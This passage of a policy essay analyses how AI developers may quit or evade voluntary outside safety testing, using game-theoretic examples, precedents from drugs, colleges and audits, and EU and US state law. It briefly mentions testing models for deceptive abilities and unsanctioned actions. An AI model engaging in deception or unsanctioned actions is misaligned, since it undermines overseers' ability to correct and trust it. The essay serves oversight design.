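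The developer and the evaluator should both report each change of status to an independent registrar, who would publish any disagreement. This makes the evaluator less likely to protect the developer by saying nothing. The registrar also needs shorter deadlines than the drug agency, because a developer could release another model in the three months the agency may take to publish an assessment. The registrar could publish a change of status within two working days and a summary of the findings within 30 days.

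The agency's procedure for animal medicines has other features worth copying. The template for withdrawal letters lists possible reasons, such as major safety problems, insufficient data or marketing strategy. The agency may return a letter that gives too little information. Companies usually have ten working days to propose deletions from the agency's report, but the agency decides whether to accept them.

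### How much developers and evaluators already disclose

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model, describing its abilities, its risks and how they tested it. These cards often mention outside evaluators, but the developer writes them, and a model it never releases may not get one. Even a released model can go without detailed safety information for weeks, as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

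AISI's publications give an independent view of some models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra. They are less useful for finding gaps in its coverage. The public learned that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 only through press reports and a letter to MPs.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on what they disclose. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers the o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI received no point for naming independent organisations with direct access to its training data, because it disclosed none. The o3 and o4-mini system card mentioned "rigorous filtering" of data, but the assessors thought this revealed nothing substantial. A register that accepted such general wording would also reveal little of substance.

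The index does reward developers for explaining some gaps. A developer can earn a point for revealing that a contract prevents it from disclosing what it pays for data, or for explaining what it doesn't know about its energy use and why. Stanford could do the same for outside testing by giving a point to developers that list every evaluator they used and explain each missing test. But a developer can withdraw from a test and release the model long before the next edition, so a periodic score for selected models can't replace a dated record of all models.

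### Counting a withdrawal as a failure

An equivalence rule for AI could count a model as not having passed if its developer withdraws it or restricts access to it after the evaluator has warned of a serious problem in writing. The model would keep that status until the same evaluator completes the test or an independent reviewer clears the model. As in the rule for doctors, a developer would also trigger the penalty if it left in return for the evaluator dropping the test.

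The wording "not having passed" is fairer than calling the model dangerous, because the evaluator hasn't finished testing it. A government department could still refuse to buy the model, just as it would refuse one that had failed. That penalty is enough to make leaving unattractive. If a developer loses as much by leaving as by failing, it does better to stay, since it might pass.

However, a rule that treats withdrawal as failure can only impose the penalty that failure already carries. Colleges fear the 24-month exclusion because they depend on federal money, but an AI developer that fails a voluntary test faces few automatic consequences. Unless a buyer or regulator acts on failures, the rule adds little to the damage that disclosing the withdrawal already does to the developer's reputation.

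The penalty's length also needs adjusting, because many AI models are obsolete within 24 months and the penalty could outlast the model it was meant to cover. It would be better to apply it to the withdrawn model and any successor built from it, and to end it for each model when that model passes safety testing. If successors weren't covered, a developer could make a small change, rename the model and claim that the warning no longer applied.

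The developer might also take the model to another evaluator. It should be free to do so, but the new evaluator should receive the earlier warning and test records, just as the Education Department receives a college's earlier accreditation records when the college changes accreditor. An evaluator that clears a model without examining the earlier warning should risk losing its own recognition.

### Developers with good reasons to leave

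Both rules could harm a developer that leaves for an innocent reason. In the example of 100 developers, 28 left the arrangement. Of these, 20 would have failed and 8 would have passed. If every exit counted as a failure, 8 of the 28 penalties (29%) would fall on developers that would have passed.

The rule would be more accurate if it penalised only exits that follow a written warning. Suppose the evaluator warns 18 of the 20 developers that would fail and mistakenly warns 4 of the 80 that would pass. Even if all 22 left, 4 of the 22 penalties (18%) would fall on developers that would have passed. The rule would miss the two failing developers that received no warning, but their exits would still appear in the register.

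A developer that received a mistaken warning could ask the independent reviewer to clear it. The college rules contain a narrower exception for religious institutions. If a college leaves or loses its accreditor for a reason related to its religious mission and unrelated to the accreditation criteria, the Education Department gives it time to find another. An AI rule could make a similar exception for a developer that shows it left because of a government order or because the evaluator failed to protect its secrets.

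Disclosure can also help innocent developers. When a drug company withdrew despite a positive opinion, the agency published its view, so the company didn't have to persuade investors that its drug would have passed. An AI developer that left testing for business reasons would benefit in the same way if the register showed that its results had been good until then.

### Tests that governments keep secret

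A public register can't list everything about a test that uses classified information. Even disclosing the existence of a test under the American executive order of June 2026 might reveal that officials consider a model unusually good at cyberattacks. A rival government could then try harder to steal the model.

The register could still record that a developer had met its testing duty, without naming the evaluator or the subject. Where this would reveal too much, officials could publish the entry after a delay or give it to a legislative committee with security clearance. They could also publish totals, such as the number of models due for testing and the number that developers withheld. But if the totals show only that one of five developers withheld a model, outsiders have no reason to put the chance that it was any particular developer above 20%. Totals would therefore do little to deter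 an individual developer.

A reviewer with security clearance should check any claim that secrecy explains a gap, so that developers can't use secrecy as a general excuse. This wouldn't help if the government wanted to hide a refusal. Officials who knew about the refusal could still apply an equivalence rule in secret, for example by denying the developer a contract, but customers and investors wouldn't find out about it.

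### Leaving before the warning

If the penalty for leaving applies only after a written warning, a developer has a reason to leave before it receives one. Until then, only the disclosure rule would apply, so the developer in the first table would leave if it put its chance of failing above 70%. If its own tests suggested a 50% chance, it would submit the model. A warning might then raise its estimate to 95%, but it would stay, because the threshold would then be 98%. If its own tests had suggested a 90% chance, it would have left before the evaluator saw the model.

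Drug companies rarely withdraw before the agency sends its questions, even though doing so would keep the assessment out of public view. This is only modest reassurance about AI. A drug company needs the agency's approval, so it has good reason to wait and see whether it can answer the questions, but an AI developer in voluntary testing doesn't need the evaluator's approval.

If the duty to submit a model began when training began, that would close part of the gap. If the developer then withheld the model, the register would show a missed test, and a buyer that required a pass could treat the model as untested. The developer could still avoid a detailed account of what was wrong with its model. A cautious evaluator could ask for the developer's own test results before receiving the model, but the developer might then run fewer tests or keep fewer records.

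## Raising the cost of being outside

A penalty that depends on a written warning can't deter a developer that leaves before the warning arrives. A testing arrangement may still keep that developer if everyone outside it loses something valuable (*S* in the decision rule). Buyers, insurers and legislators can increase this loss by reserving benefits for developers that stay, and the arrangement can hold a deposit that developers lose if they leave. If a legal backstop requires an examination that is likely to find the same fault, a developer also gains less by leaving the voluntary one.

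### Benefits that end when a developer leaves

In 2012, a purchasing rule helped to bring Apple back to EPEAT, a register of computers and other electronics that meet environmental standards. The standards cover, among other things, how easily recyclers can take a product apart. American federal agencies had to choose registered products for at least 95% of their purchases in the categories EPEAT covered, and many cities and universities had similar rules. In late June, Apple asked EPEAT to remove 39 of its products. EPEAT's chief executive, Robert Frisbee, said Apple had told him its design direction no longer fitted the register's requirements. Apple had just launched a thin MacBook Pro with a battery glued to its case, which made the laptop hard to take apart.

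San Francisco soon announced that its departments would stop buying Apple's desktops and laptops. On 13 July Bob Mansfield, Apple's head of hardware engineering, called the removal a mistake in a public letter and put all eligible products back on the register. He mentioned disappointed customers but not lost contracts, so embarrassment may have mattered as much as the purchasing rules. Apple's departure was also public knowledge, whereas an AI developer's decision to withhold a model rarely is.

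Apple didn't have to redesign the laptop. It registered the new MacBook Pro with the top rating, and in October EPEAT concluded after a review that thin laptops from several manufacturers met its standard. EPEAT had interpreted the standard generously, for example by accepting an external port as a way to upgrade a computer. An evaluator that wants a developer to return could be tempted to interpret a safety test just as generously.

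A buyer of AI models should buy only from developers that take part in safety testing, and should judge each model separately. Suppose a government spends $75 million a year on each of four models from one developer. If one model fails its test, the government stops buying that model and the developer loses $75 million a year. If the developer leaves testing, the government stops buying all four and the developer loses $300 million a year. A developer that is certain one model will fail therefore has a strong reason to stay in testing, which it wouldn't have if the government bought whichever models had passed.

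The rule must also let the government end existing contracts, because a developer with a two-year contract may replace the withheld model before renewal. Even then, officials might grant an exemption if their department depends on the developer. The threat to stop buying would be more believable if the department had a second supplier.

Legislators can offer developers protection from lawsuits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced that February as SB 3444, would free a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have to either publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, agree to follow the EU's safety requirements, or sign a suitable agreement with a federal agency. If a developer put its chance of losing a $5 billion lawsuit at 1%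 a year, this protection would be worth $50 million a year. But the developer could leave the federal agreement and keep the protection by publishing the documents instead. People harmed by a model may also have nobody else to sue.

An insurer could make outside testing a condition of cover and require the developer to report any withdrawal from it. The insurer, which has money at stake, would then know about the withdrawal even if the public did not. This would have little effect on a developer rich enough to bear its own losses, and insurers are unlikely to cover the largest losses that a frontier model might cause. Insurance may have more influence on the smaller companies that build products on these models, and those companies could then ask the developer for test results.

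Early information is easier to provide. An evaluator could tell members about new test methods in advance, or about weaknesses it keeps finding in other developers' models. However, it shouldn't withhold urgent warnings from a developer that has left, because that would expose the developer's customers to danger. Only less urgent information can therefore serve as a reward, and a large developer may already know most of it.

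### How large a deposit would have to be

A deposit is easier to adjust than these benefits. The developer hands over money when it joins, gets it back if it completes the tests, and loses it if it leaves early. It must get the money back even if its model fails. Otherwise, a developer that expects its model to fail would lose the deposit whether it stayed or left, so the deposit would give it no extra reason to stay.

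Suppose a published failure would cost a developer $500 million, and the developer thinks it has a 60% chance of failing. Staying in testing then costs it $300 million on average. If outsiders notice half of all exits, and assume a 71% chance that a developer they see leaving would have failed, leaving costs it 0.5 × 0.71 × $500 million, or $177.5 million on average. To keep the developer in testing, a deposit that it loses by leaving must cover the difference of $122.5 million. If outsiders notice every exit, leaving costs $355 million and the developer stays without a deposit.

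| Developer's chance of failing | Deposit needed if outsiders notice half of exits | Deposit needed if they notice all exits |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $122.5 million | None |
| 80% | $222.5 million | $45 million |
| 95% | $297.5 million | $120 million |

A deposit of about $120 million is just enough to stop a developer with a 60% chance of failing from leaving testing. If every exit were public, the same deposit would be enough for a developer with a 95% chance of failing. In this example, a public register deters exit as much as adding $177.5 million to the deposit would, without tying up anyone's money.

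The size of the deposit also depends on how likely the developer is to lose it. If the developer thinks it has a one-in-four chance of getting the money back in court, the deposit must rise from $122.5 million to about $163 million. The deposit can be smaller if the developer would also lose other benefits by leaving, as long as those benefits are equally certain to end.

A deposit costs developers money even if none of them leaves testing. If a $122.5 million deposit earns five percentage points less than the developer could earn elsewhere, the developer loses about $6 million a year. A large developer could afford that, but a smaller one might be unable to raise the deposit. Setting the deposit as a share of revenue would help, although a small company with one product may have more to lose from a bad finding than its revenue suggests.

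An AI developer's signed promise to pay $120 million if it leaves testing would be weak if the developer ran short of cash or refused to pay, so an independent bank should hold the money from the start. American states have faced this risk with coal companies, which must guarantee the cost of restoring land before they mine it. Some states let financially strong companies guarantee it themselves, without setting aside cash or buying a bond. When several of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, states held promises from them for more than $2 billion of restoration work.

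The evaluator shouldn't receive a forfeited deposit, because it could then profit by driving the developer out with an unbearable test. Rival developers shouldn't receive it either. The money could go into a public fund for testing other models, as long as the evaluator in the dispute couldn't draw on the fund that year.

An American court could also strike down a $120 million deposit in a private contract. Courts generally won't enforce a term that makes one side pay much more than a reasonable estimate of the other side's loss. An evaluator might lose a few million dollars in staff time and fees when a developer leaves, and most of the remaining harm falls on the public. A legislature could avoid this problem by setting the deposit in a statute, but a legislature willing to do that might prefer to require testing directly.

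### What binds a developer that leaves in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives public officials more power over a developer outside voluntary testing than any American state law does. A developer that puts one of the most powerful models on the European market must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office.

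Under Article 92, the AI Office may run its own evaluation of a model to investigate a serious risk across the EU, or to judge whether the developer has complied when the developer's documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

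Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a developer that breaks the rules and to one that refuses access for an evaluation, so Europe has something close to an equivalence rule. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, more than the total cost of a published failure in the deposit example. The actual fine could be far smaller, because the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

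The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories a recognised way to show compliance, and the Commission takes their commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines. A developer that quits the Code, or never signed it, like Meta, must show compliance by other adequate means and can expect more requests for information. The AI Office can still evaluate its model.

This power is an imperfect substitute for voluntary testing before release. The AI Office can use it only on one of the grounds in Article 92, and it may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before it asks for access. By the end of that process, the developer may have been selling the model for months.

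### What binds it in three American states

California, New York and Illinois have similar laws for large frontier developers. These are companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). The framework must describe how the developer approaches using third parties to assess those risks, but the law does not require outside testing. A developer whose framework promises to give every new model to an outside evaluator would break the law by withholding one while that promise is in force, which also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

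When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of how far outside evaluators were involved, which makes a missing test easier to notice. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The state therefore receives some information about models that the developer never releases, but only as summarized by the developer.

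The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In the deposit example, that would add only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of failure at which the developer leaves. A state lawsuit would also attract publicity, which could cost the developer far more than the penalty.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires a framework and a report on each new model, but no audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (New York State Senate, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. It could probably use this power to require developers to report abandoned tests, without a new statute.

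Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Each year the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules on its framework, reports and public statements. The auditor does not have to test whether the model is dangerous, so a developer that carefully follows a weak framework could still get a good report.

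The auditor must be able to see unredacted documents, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result. An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly bill, which has the same audit clause, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for the first failure to have an audit and $3 million for each later one. It also protects safety employees who report a serious danger to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would need another rule to protect them.

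One of California's two newer laws on evaluators is SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By the start of 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which will assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. If a developer hires one and is later sued over harm from its model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a weak reason to stay with an evaluator, because a developer can't know in advance how much weight a court will give the audit.

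The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. According to a digest of the bill on CalMatters, it bans auditors from negotiating for a job with a company they are auditing. An auditor that broke the rules could lose its place on the registry, but a developer can still dismiss an honest auditor.

The table compares the ways in which a developer might use these laws' gaps to escape an unfavourable finding.

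| Law | Can the developer change auditor? | Can it amend its own framework? | Can it escape by moving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, the Commission chooses its own experts | Yes, but its duties under the Act remain | Only by keeping the model off the European market |
| California SB 53 | Yes, no audit is compulsory | Yes, with a published justification within 30 days | Probably not while it does business in California |
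| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Yes, hiring an auditor is voluntary | These laws require no framework | It has no duty to escape |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, it selects the auditor each year | Yes, on the same terms as in California | Probably not while it develops or offers models in Illinois |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, no audit is compulsory | Yes, on the same terms as in California | Only for models with no development, release or operation in New York |

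### Changing the auditor

The weakness in the Illinois audit is that the duty to publish begins only when the developer receives the report. It then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Suppose the auditor warns Larkfield, the invented developer, in October that the draft report will describe serious breaches. Larkfield dismisses the auditor before the final report arrives, so it never has to publish that report, and hires another auditor who may be more forgiving.

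The Act includes no procedure for dismissing an auditor and no duty to announce a dismissal. The state could still object that Larkfield has to let the first auditor finish, because the Act says an auditor "shall produce a report". But Larkfield may also have stopped the auditor from copying documents or taking notes, since the Act allows such restrictions for security, and the auditor could then leave with little evidence.

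Publicly traded American companies face a stricter rule for their financial auditors. When an auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company must announce it within four business days and describe certain disagreements with the auditor from the previous two years. The former auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Illinois could copy this rule at little expense, and could also require the new AI auditor to read its predecessor's draft.

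A regulator could go further and choose the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than the others to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the factories' choice of auditor. AI regulators would also have fewer qualified auditors to assign.

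### Amending the framework or moving

All three states let a developer change its framework and publish the new version, with a justification, up to 30 days later. Larkfield could drop its promise of outside cyber testing on 1 June, release a model without that testing on 8 June and publish its reasons on 1 July. Larkfield would still have to disclose in its report on the model, due by the release date, that no outside evaluator had been involved, so the public would learn of the missing test before the reason for it.

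None of the laws requires the justification to be good, although the developer can't make materially false or misleading statements about its risks or its compliance. Legislators could close most of this gap by making a weaker framework apply only to models whose training begins after the developer publishes it. Larkfield would then have to keep its promise for any model it already had reason to worry about.

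A developer gains little by moving its office out of a state if it keeps its customers there. New York's law covers any model that a company develops, deploys or operates "in whole or in part" in the state, and Illinois's requirement that large developers file a statement there uses the same words. Larkfield could move its headquarters to Texas, but it would still have to comply with New York's law if it sold the model to New Yorkers. The law might not cover a model that Larkfield developed and used only in Texas. That exception matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during internal tests.

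A developer can also change which government it reports to. In California and New York, officials may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's. Illinois allows this for its whole law if the federal rule also requires independent audits. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it has also broken the state law. It can later cancel its choice, but the state's duties then apply again.

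This is a useful pattern for voluntary testing, because a developer that leaves one system immediately becomes subject to another. But a developer could still leave the federal system when its auditor was about to criticise it, then start again under Illinois law with an auditor it had chosen. The Illinois text does not require the federal auditor to pass on unfinished findings. Congress could also remove the state duties by overriding state AI laws.

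### Models that anyone can download

The US government's own testing has a larger gap. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), the review process the White House was completing in August 2026 covered only closed models, which stay under their developers' control. It exempted open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and change. Developers of such models include Meta, Nvidia, China's DeepSeek and Moonshot, and France's Mistral. The exemption was probably meant to help American companies compete with Chinese ones.

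A developer that expected a bad result could avoid the review by publishing its model's parameters, since models released this way are exempt. Few would publish their best model, because rivals could then use it without paying. But a company that already gives its models away would lose nothing by relying on the exemption, and its closed rivals could fairly complain that staying in testing puts them at a disadvantage. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies.

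An evaluator can test a published open-weight model without permission, so the developer can't prevent a finding by refusing access. But the finding comes too late to recall the model, because people will already have copies. The state laws are better designed for this case because they define deployment as making a model available for use, modification or copying. That covers an open-weight release, so a large developer would still have to provide its report on the model.

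### A standards body for the industry

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a more permanent arrangement, an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the brokerage regulator. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes two stages. At first, developers would voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

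In the first stage, a developer could leave as easily as it can leave CAISI. It might have an extra reason to leave, because compulsory testing would follow only if the voluntary tests worked, and a major developer's departure would make them look less successful. Legislators could remove this incentive by setting the start date for compulsory testing in advance.

The leading AI companies would pay for the new body, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). If five companies paid equal shares and one left, the body would lose a fifth of its income. It could then face the same pressure to soften a report as a small evaluator does, even with the mostly independent board that Hassabis suggested. New York and Illinois avoid this problem by charging every large frontier developer a share of their own offices' running costs. A federal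 levy could do the same for the standards body and reduce its need for gifts. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI gave it for running AI models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with one from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. The agency's oversight would not be voluntary, so a developer could not escape it by leaving. This would be the strongest backstop, but a mistaken decision by the agency would do more damage than a mistaken report from an evaluator.

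Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body by mid-September. OpenAI was also supporting the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators. If it became law, a developer that sent its evaluators away would be breaking it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the problems testers find.

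### When rivals punish a developer together

Developers could also penalise a former member themselves. They might agree to stop sharing security information with it, or those that run cloud services might refuse to rent it computing power. This would be legally dangerous in the United States, because an agreement among competitors to cut off another company can be an illegal boycott even if they believe the boycott makes the public safer.

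In 1961 the Supreme Court considered a similar mixture of safety testing and punishment. The American Gas Association tested gas appliances and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners, whose heater had not received the seal, claimed that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that gas companies in the association refused to supply gas for its heaters. The court allowed the lawsuit to proceed because an agreement to refuse gas could break competition law. A cloud company that refused to sell computing to a rival that lacked a safety certificate could face a similar claim.

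A joint penalty can be unlawful even when a government agency oversees the body that imposes it. The New York Stock Exchange, which the SEC supervised, ordered its members to cut their private wire connections to the firms of Harold Silver, a Texas dealer, and would not tell him why. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that the exchange had broken competition law by doing this without notice or a hearing. An AI standards body should therefore give a developer its reasons and a chance to reply before imposing any penalty.

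Later decisions have been more tolerant of groups that exclude a member, particularly when the group lacks market power and controls nothing its rivals need. The leading AI developers would struggle to use that defence if they acted together. They would be legally safer if an independent body published its findings under fixed rules and each company then decided for itself whether to keep doing business with the developer that had left. A government can also impose the penalty by law, so the companies don't have to agree on one.

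Hassabis's standards body could coordinate a slowdown in development if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Competitors that agree to delay their products are usually restricting competition, even if the delay is wise, so Congress might need to authorise such agreements explicitly.

Fear of such a lawsuit can cause withdrawals. In March 2023 the reinsurer Munich Re left the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance, a UN-backed climate group, citing the risk of breaking competition law. Several other large insurers left in May, after American state attorneys general sent the members a letter questioning whether the group was legal. Members of an AI arrangement could have a similar reason to leave if they have promised to punish anyone that does.

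## Keeping developers willing to join and to accept bad findings

Making it harder to leave an arrangement gives developers more reason not to join. Suppose membership is worth $20 million to a developer, mainly because customers trust members more, and a published failure would cost it $100 million. If nobody can leave, the developer joins only if it thinks its chance of failing is below 20%. A developer that estimates its chance at 30% stays out, and the public learns nothing about its models.

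If members can leave quietly without penalty, the developer with a 30% chance of a bad finding joins. But so does one with a 90% chance, which can benefit from customers' trust until its tests go badly and then leave. Once customers realise this, they will trust members less, and the safest developers will gain less by joining.

### Who joins a lenient scheme

The American chemical industry had this problem with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that its trade association introduced in 1989. The industry's reputation had suffered after an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) summarises his research on the programme, which found that a few large, relatively clean companies joined, but dirtier ones were generally more likely to. Members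 did not cut their toxic emissions any faster than other companies, and may have cut them more slowly. For its first decade, the programme let members monitor themselves and never expelled any for breaking the rules.

Lenox suggests that heavy polluters may have joined for legal protection, because a company that follows an industry code can cite this in court as evidence that it was not negligent. Some clean companies may have stayed out because membership would have damaged their reputation.

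Lenox and Jennifer Nash then compared four trade-association programmes, using a sample of more than 4,000 American companies in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier companies were more likely to join at least one programme, and cleaner companies were more likely to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Lenox and Nash only speculated that expulsion explained the difference, and other causes are hard to rule out with only four programmes.

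Strict rules can also drive members away. Nash has warned that a trade association risks alienating companies by regulating them, because they can benefit from its lobbying without joining. Each expulsion from an AI testing arrangement would also leave one fewer developer to test.

A scheme can start leniently and become stricter. Responsible Care began without effective outside inspection or a way to punish members. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business and by one of Lenox's co-authors, cites a federal report that credits their research with helping the programme fulfil its promise. An AI arrangement could do the same, but its founding agreement should set dates for tightening the rules. Otherwise, members that joined for the lenient rules could block the change.

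### Why evaluators hide failures

Evaluators that compete for developers have a reason to keep failures secret. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) models a market in which sellers choose who certifies their products and can try an easier certifier if a strict one rejects them. Sellers don't want buyers to know about a rejection, so a certifier gains nothing by publishing it. Academic journals, for example, rarely list the papers they reject. Some companies that disliked a proposed credit rating paid the agency a "break-up fee", and the rating could then remain unpublished.

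Competition can also lead an open certifier to disclose less. In 2009 the College Board, which runs the SAT, began letting American students choose which of their scores colleges would see. The rival ACT already allowed this, and Stanford's head of admissions asked whether the College Board was worried about losing market share.

Some invented numbers can illustrate a surprising result of the model. Suppose half of all AI models are excellent and half are adequate, and developers don't know which kind they have. Customers pay 100 for a model they know is excellent, 50 for one they know is adequate, and 75 if they can't tell. A strict evaluator passes only excellent models, while a lenient one passes both kinds. A developer that fails the strict test can still go to the lenient evaluator, but the delay reduces its earnings by a tenth.

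If failures are secret, every developer tries the strict test first. Customers realise that any model with only a lenient certificate must have failed the strict test, so they pay 50 for it, which is worth 45 to the developer after the delay. Developers therefore earn 72.5 on average, while one that went straight to the lenient evaluator would earn 50.

If the strict evaluator must publish failures, customers can see that a developer who went straight to the lenient evaluator has not failed the strict test. Customers pay that developer 75, which is more than 72.5, so developers stop taking the strict test. Developers earn more, but customers can no longer tell excellent models from adequate ones.

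Farhi and colleagues conclude that compulsory disclosure of rejections never harms sellers as a group but may leave buyers less informed. It can also reduce quality, because sellers who no longer plan to take the strict test invest less in their products.

If a public register of AI tests exposes failures, developers who can choose their evaluator may go to a more lenient one. The register works better if developers must take a particular test, like the licensing exams that American states set for some professions.

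### Grades instead of pass or fail

In the same example, an evaluator that reported whether each model was excellent or adequate would give developers 75 on average, because nobody would need a second test. Customers would also know the quality of what they were buying. Farhi and colleagues find that graded results are more likely when grading is cheap and sellers are impatient, as AI developers usually are. But a seller that only needs buyers to accept its product may prefer a simple pass, because buyers then can't tell a weak product from better ones. A developer whose largest customer requires only a pass might resist grades for this reason.

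Grading the results can also give a developer a reason to stay after a narrow failure. Suppose leaving costs $40 million and any failure on a pass-or-fail test costs $100 million. A developer that is certain to fail will leave, however small the fault. If a graded report of a minor fault costs only $30 million, a developer with a minor fault will stay. A developer with a disastrous fault will still leave, so the public still won't get the finding it needs most, although it can be more suspicious of any developer that leaves.

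The public also loses a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable models. A hospital might read "moderate risk" as permission to use a model that would have failed a pass/fail test. Developers may find it easier to persuade an evaluator to raise a grade slightly than to turn a failure into a pass. An evaluator can reduce both problems by publishing in advance which grades count as a failure.

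### Fixed thresholds and a right of reply

A developer may stay out of testing because it fears an unfair finding. Setting the threshold before the test makes it harder for anyone to change the standard to suit a rival or a politician. Robert Pitofsky, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, a competition regulator, warned in *Self Regulation and Antitrust* that companies can use self-regulation to damage rivals they fear they can't beat in the market. He said clear and fair procedures can help prevent this.

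A fixed threshold reassures developers whose models are clearly below it, but gives those whose models are clearly above it a reason to leave early. It may also leave the public less protected against dangers that nobody thought to include. AISI's July 2026 challenge, for example, was meant to measure cybersecurity skills, not to find out whether models would take unsanctioned actions. An evaluator should therefore be free to report a danger that its thresholds don't cover, perhaps without any automatic penalty. It should also keep the test questions secret so that developers can't train their models to pass.

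A right of reply lets the developer publish its answer alongside the finding. The reply reduces the damage most when the finding is wrong. NSS Labs, for example, eventually conceded that its results for CrowdStrike's product were wrong. But a large company can obscure a short finding with a long technical rebuttal that most readers can't judge. The evaluator could limit the reply to the length of the finding and publish after ten working days whether or not the reply has arrived.

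### A 60-day cure period

A cure period could do more to keep a developer in testing, because it lets the developer fix a fault before the finding is published. In the earlier example, a published failure would cost the developer $100 million and leaving would cost it $40 million, including $30 million from outsiders' suspicion. Under the decision rule, the developer would leave if it thought its chance of failing was above 40%.

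Now suppose the evaluator gives the developer 60 days to fix any fault, tests the model again, and publishes both results. Customers read about a problem the developer has already fixed, so the finding costs only $50 million. Leaving still costs $40 million, because outsiders have no reason to think that a developer that left has fixed anything.

| Chance of failing | Expected loss from staying, no cure period | Expected loss from staying, 60-day cure period | Expected loss from leaving | What the developer does |
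|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $30 million | $15 million | $40 million | Stays either way |
| 50% | $50 million | $25 million | $40 million | Stays only with the cure period |
| 70% | $70 million | $35 million | $40 million | Stays only with the cure period |
| 90% | $90 million | $45 million | $40 million | Leaves either way |

With the cure period, a developer would leave only if its chance of failing were above 80%, instead of 40%. If every exit were also public, leaving would cost $70 million, and even a developer certain to fail would stay. The cure period also encourages developers to join. In the example where membership is worth $20 million and nobody can leave, a developer would now join if its chance of failing were below 40%, instead of 20%.

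The benefit is smaller if outsiders assume that even a developer that left has repaired its model. Their suspicion would then cost the developer only $15 million, so it would leave if its chance of failing were above 50%. The evaluator should therefore never vouch for a repair it hasn't tested.

The cure period keeps the public from learning about the fault for up to 60 days, and if the model is already on sale, customers keep using it. It also gives developers less reason to find faults before the test. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million on safety work that would cut its chance of failing from 40% to 10%. Without a cure period, the work would reduce its expected loss from failing by $30 million, which is more than the work costs. With one, the reduction would be only $15 million, so the developer might wait to see whether the evaluator finds the fault, and a fault the evaluator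 missed would go unrepaired.

An agreement could refuse a cure period for any fault the developer already knew about and had not disclosed to the evaluator. It could also bar the developer from releasing the model during the 60 days, or require temporary safeguards if the model is already on sale.

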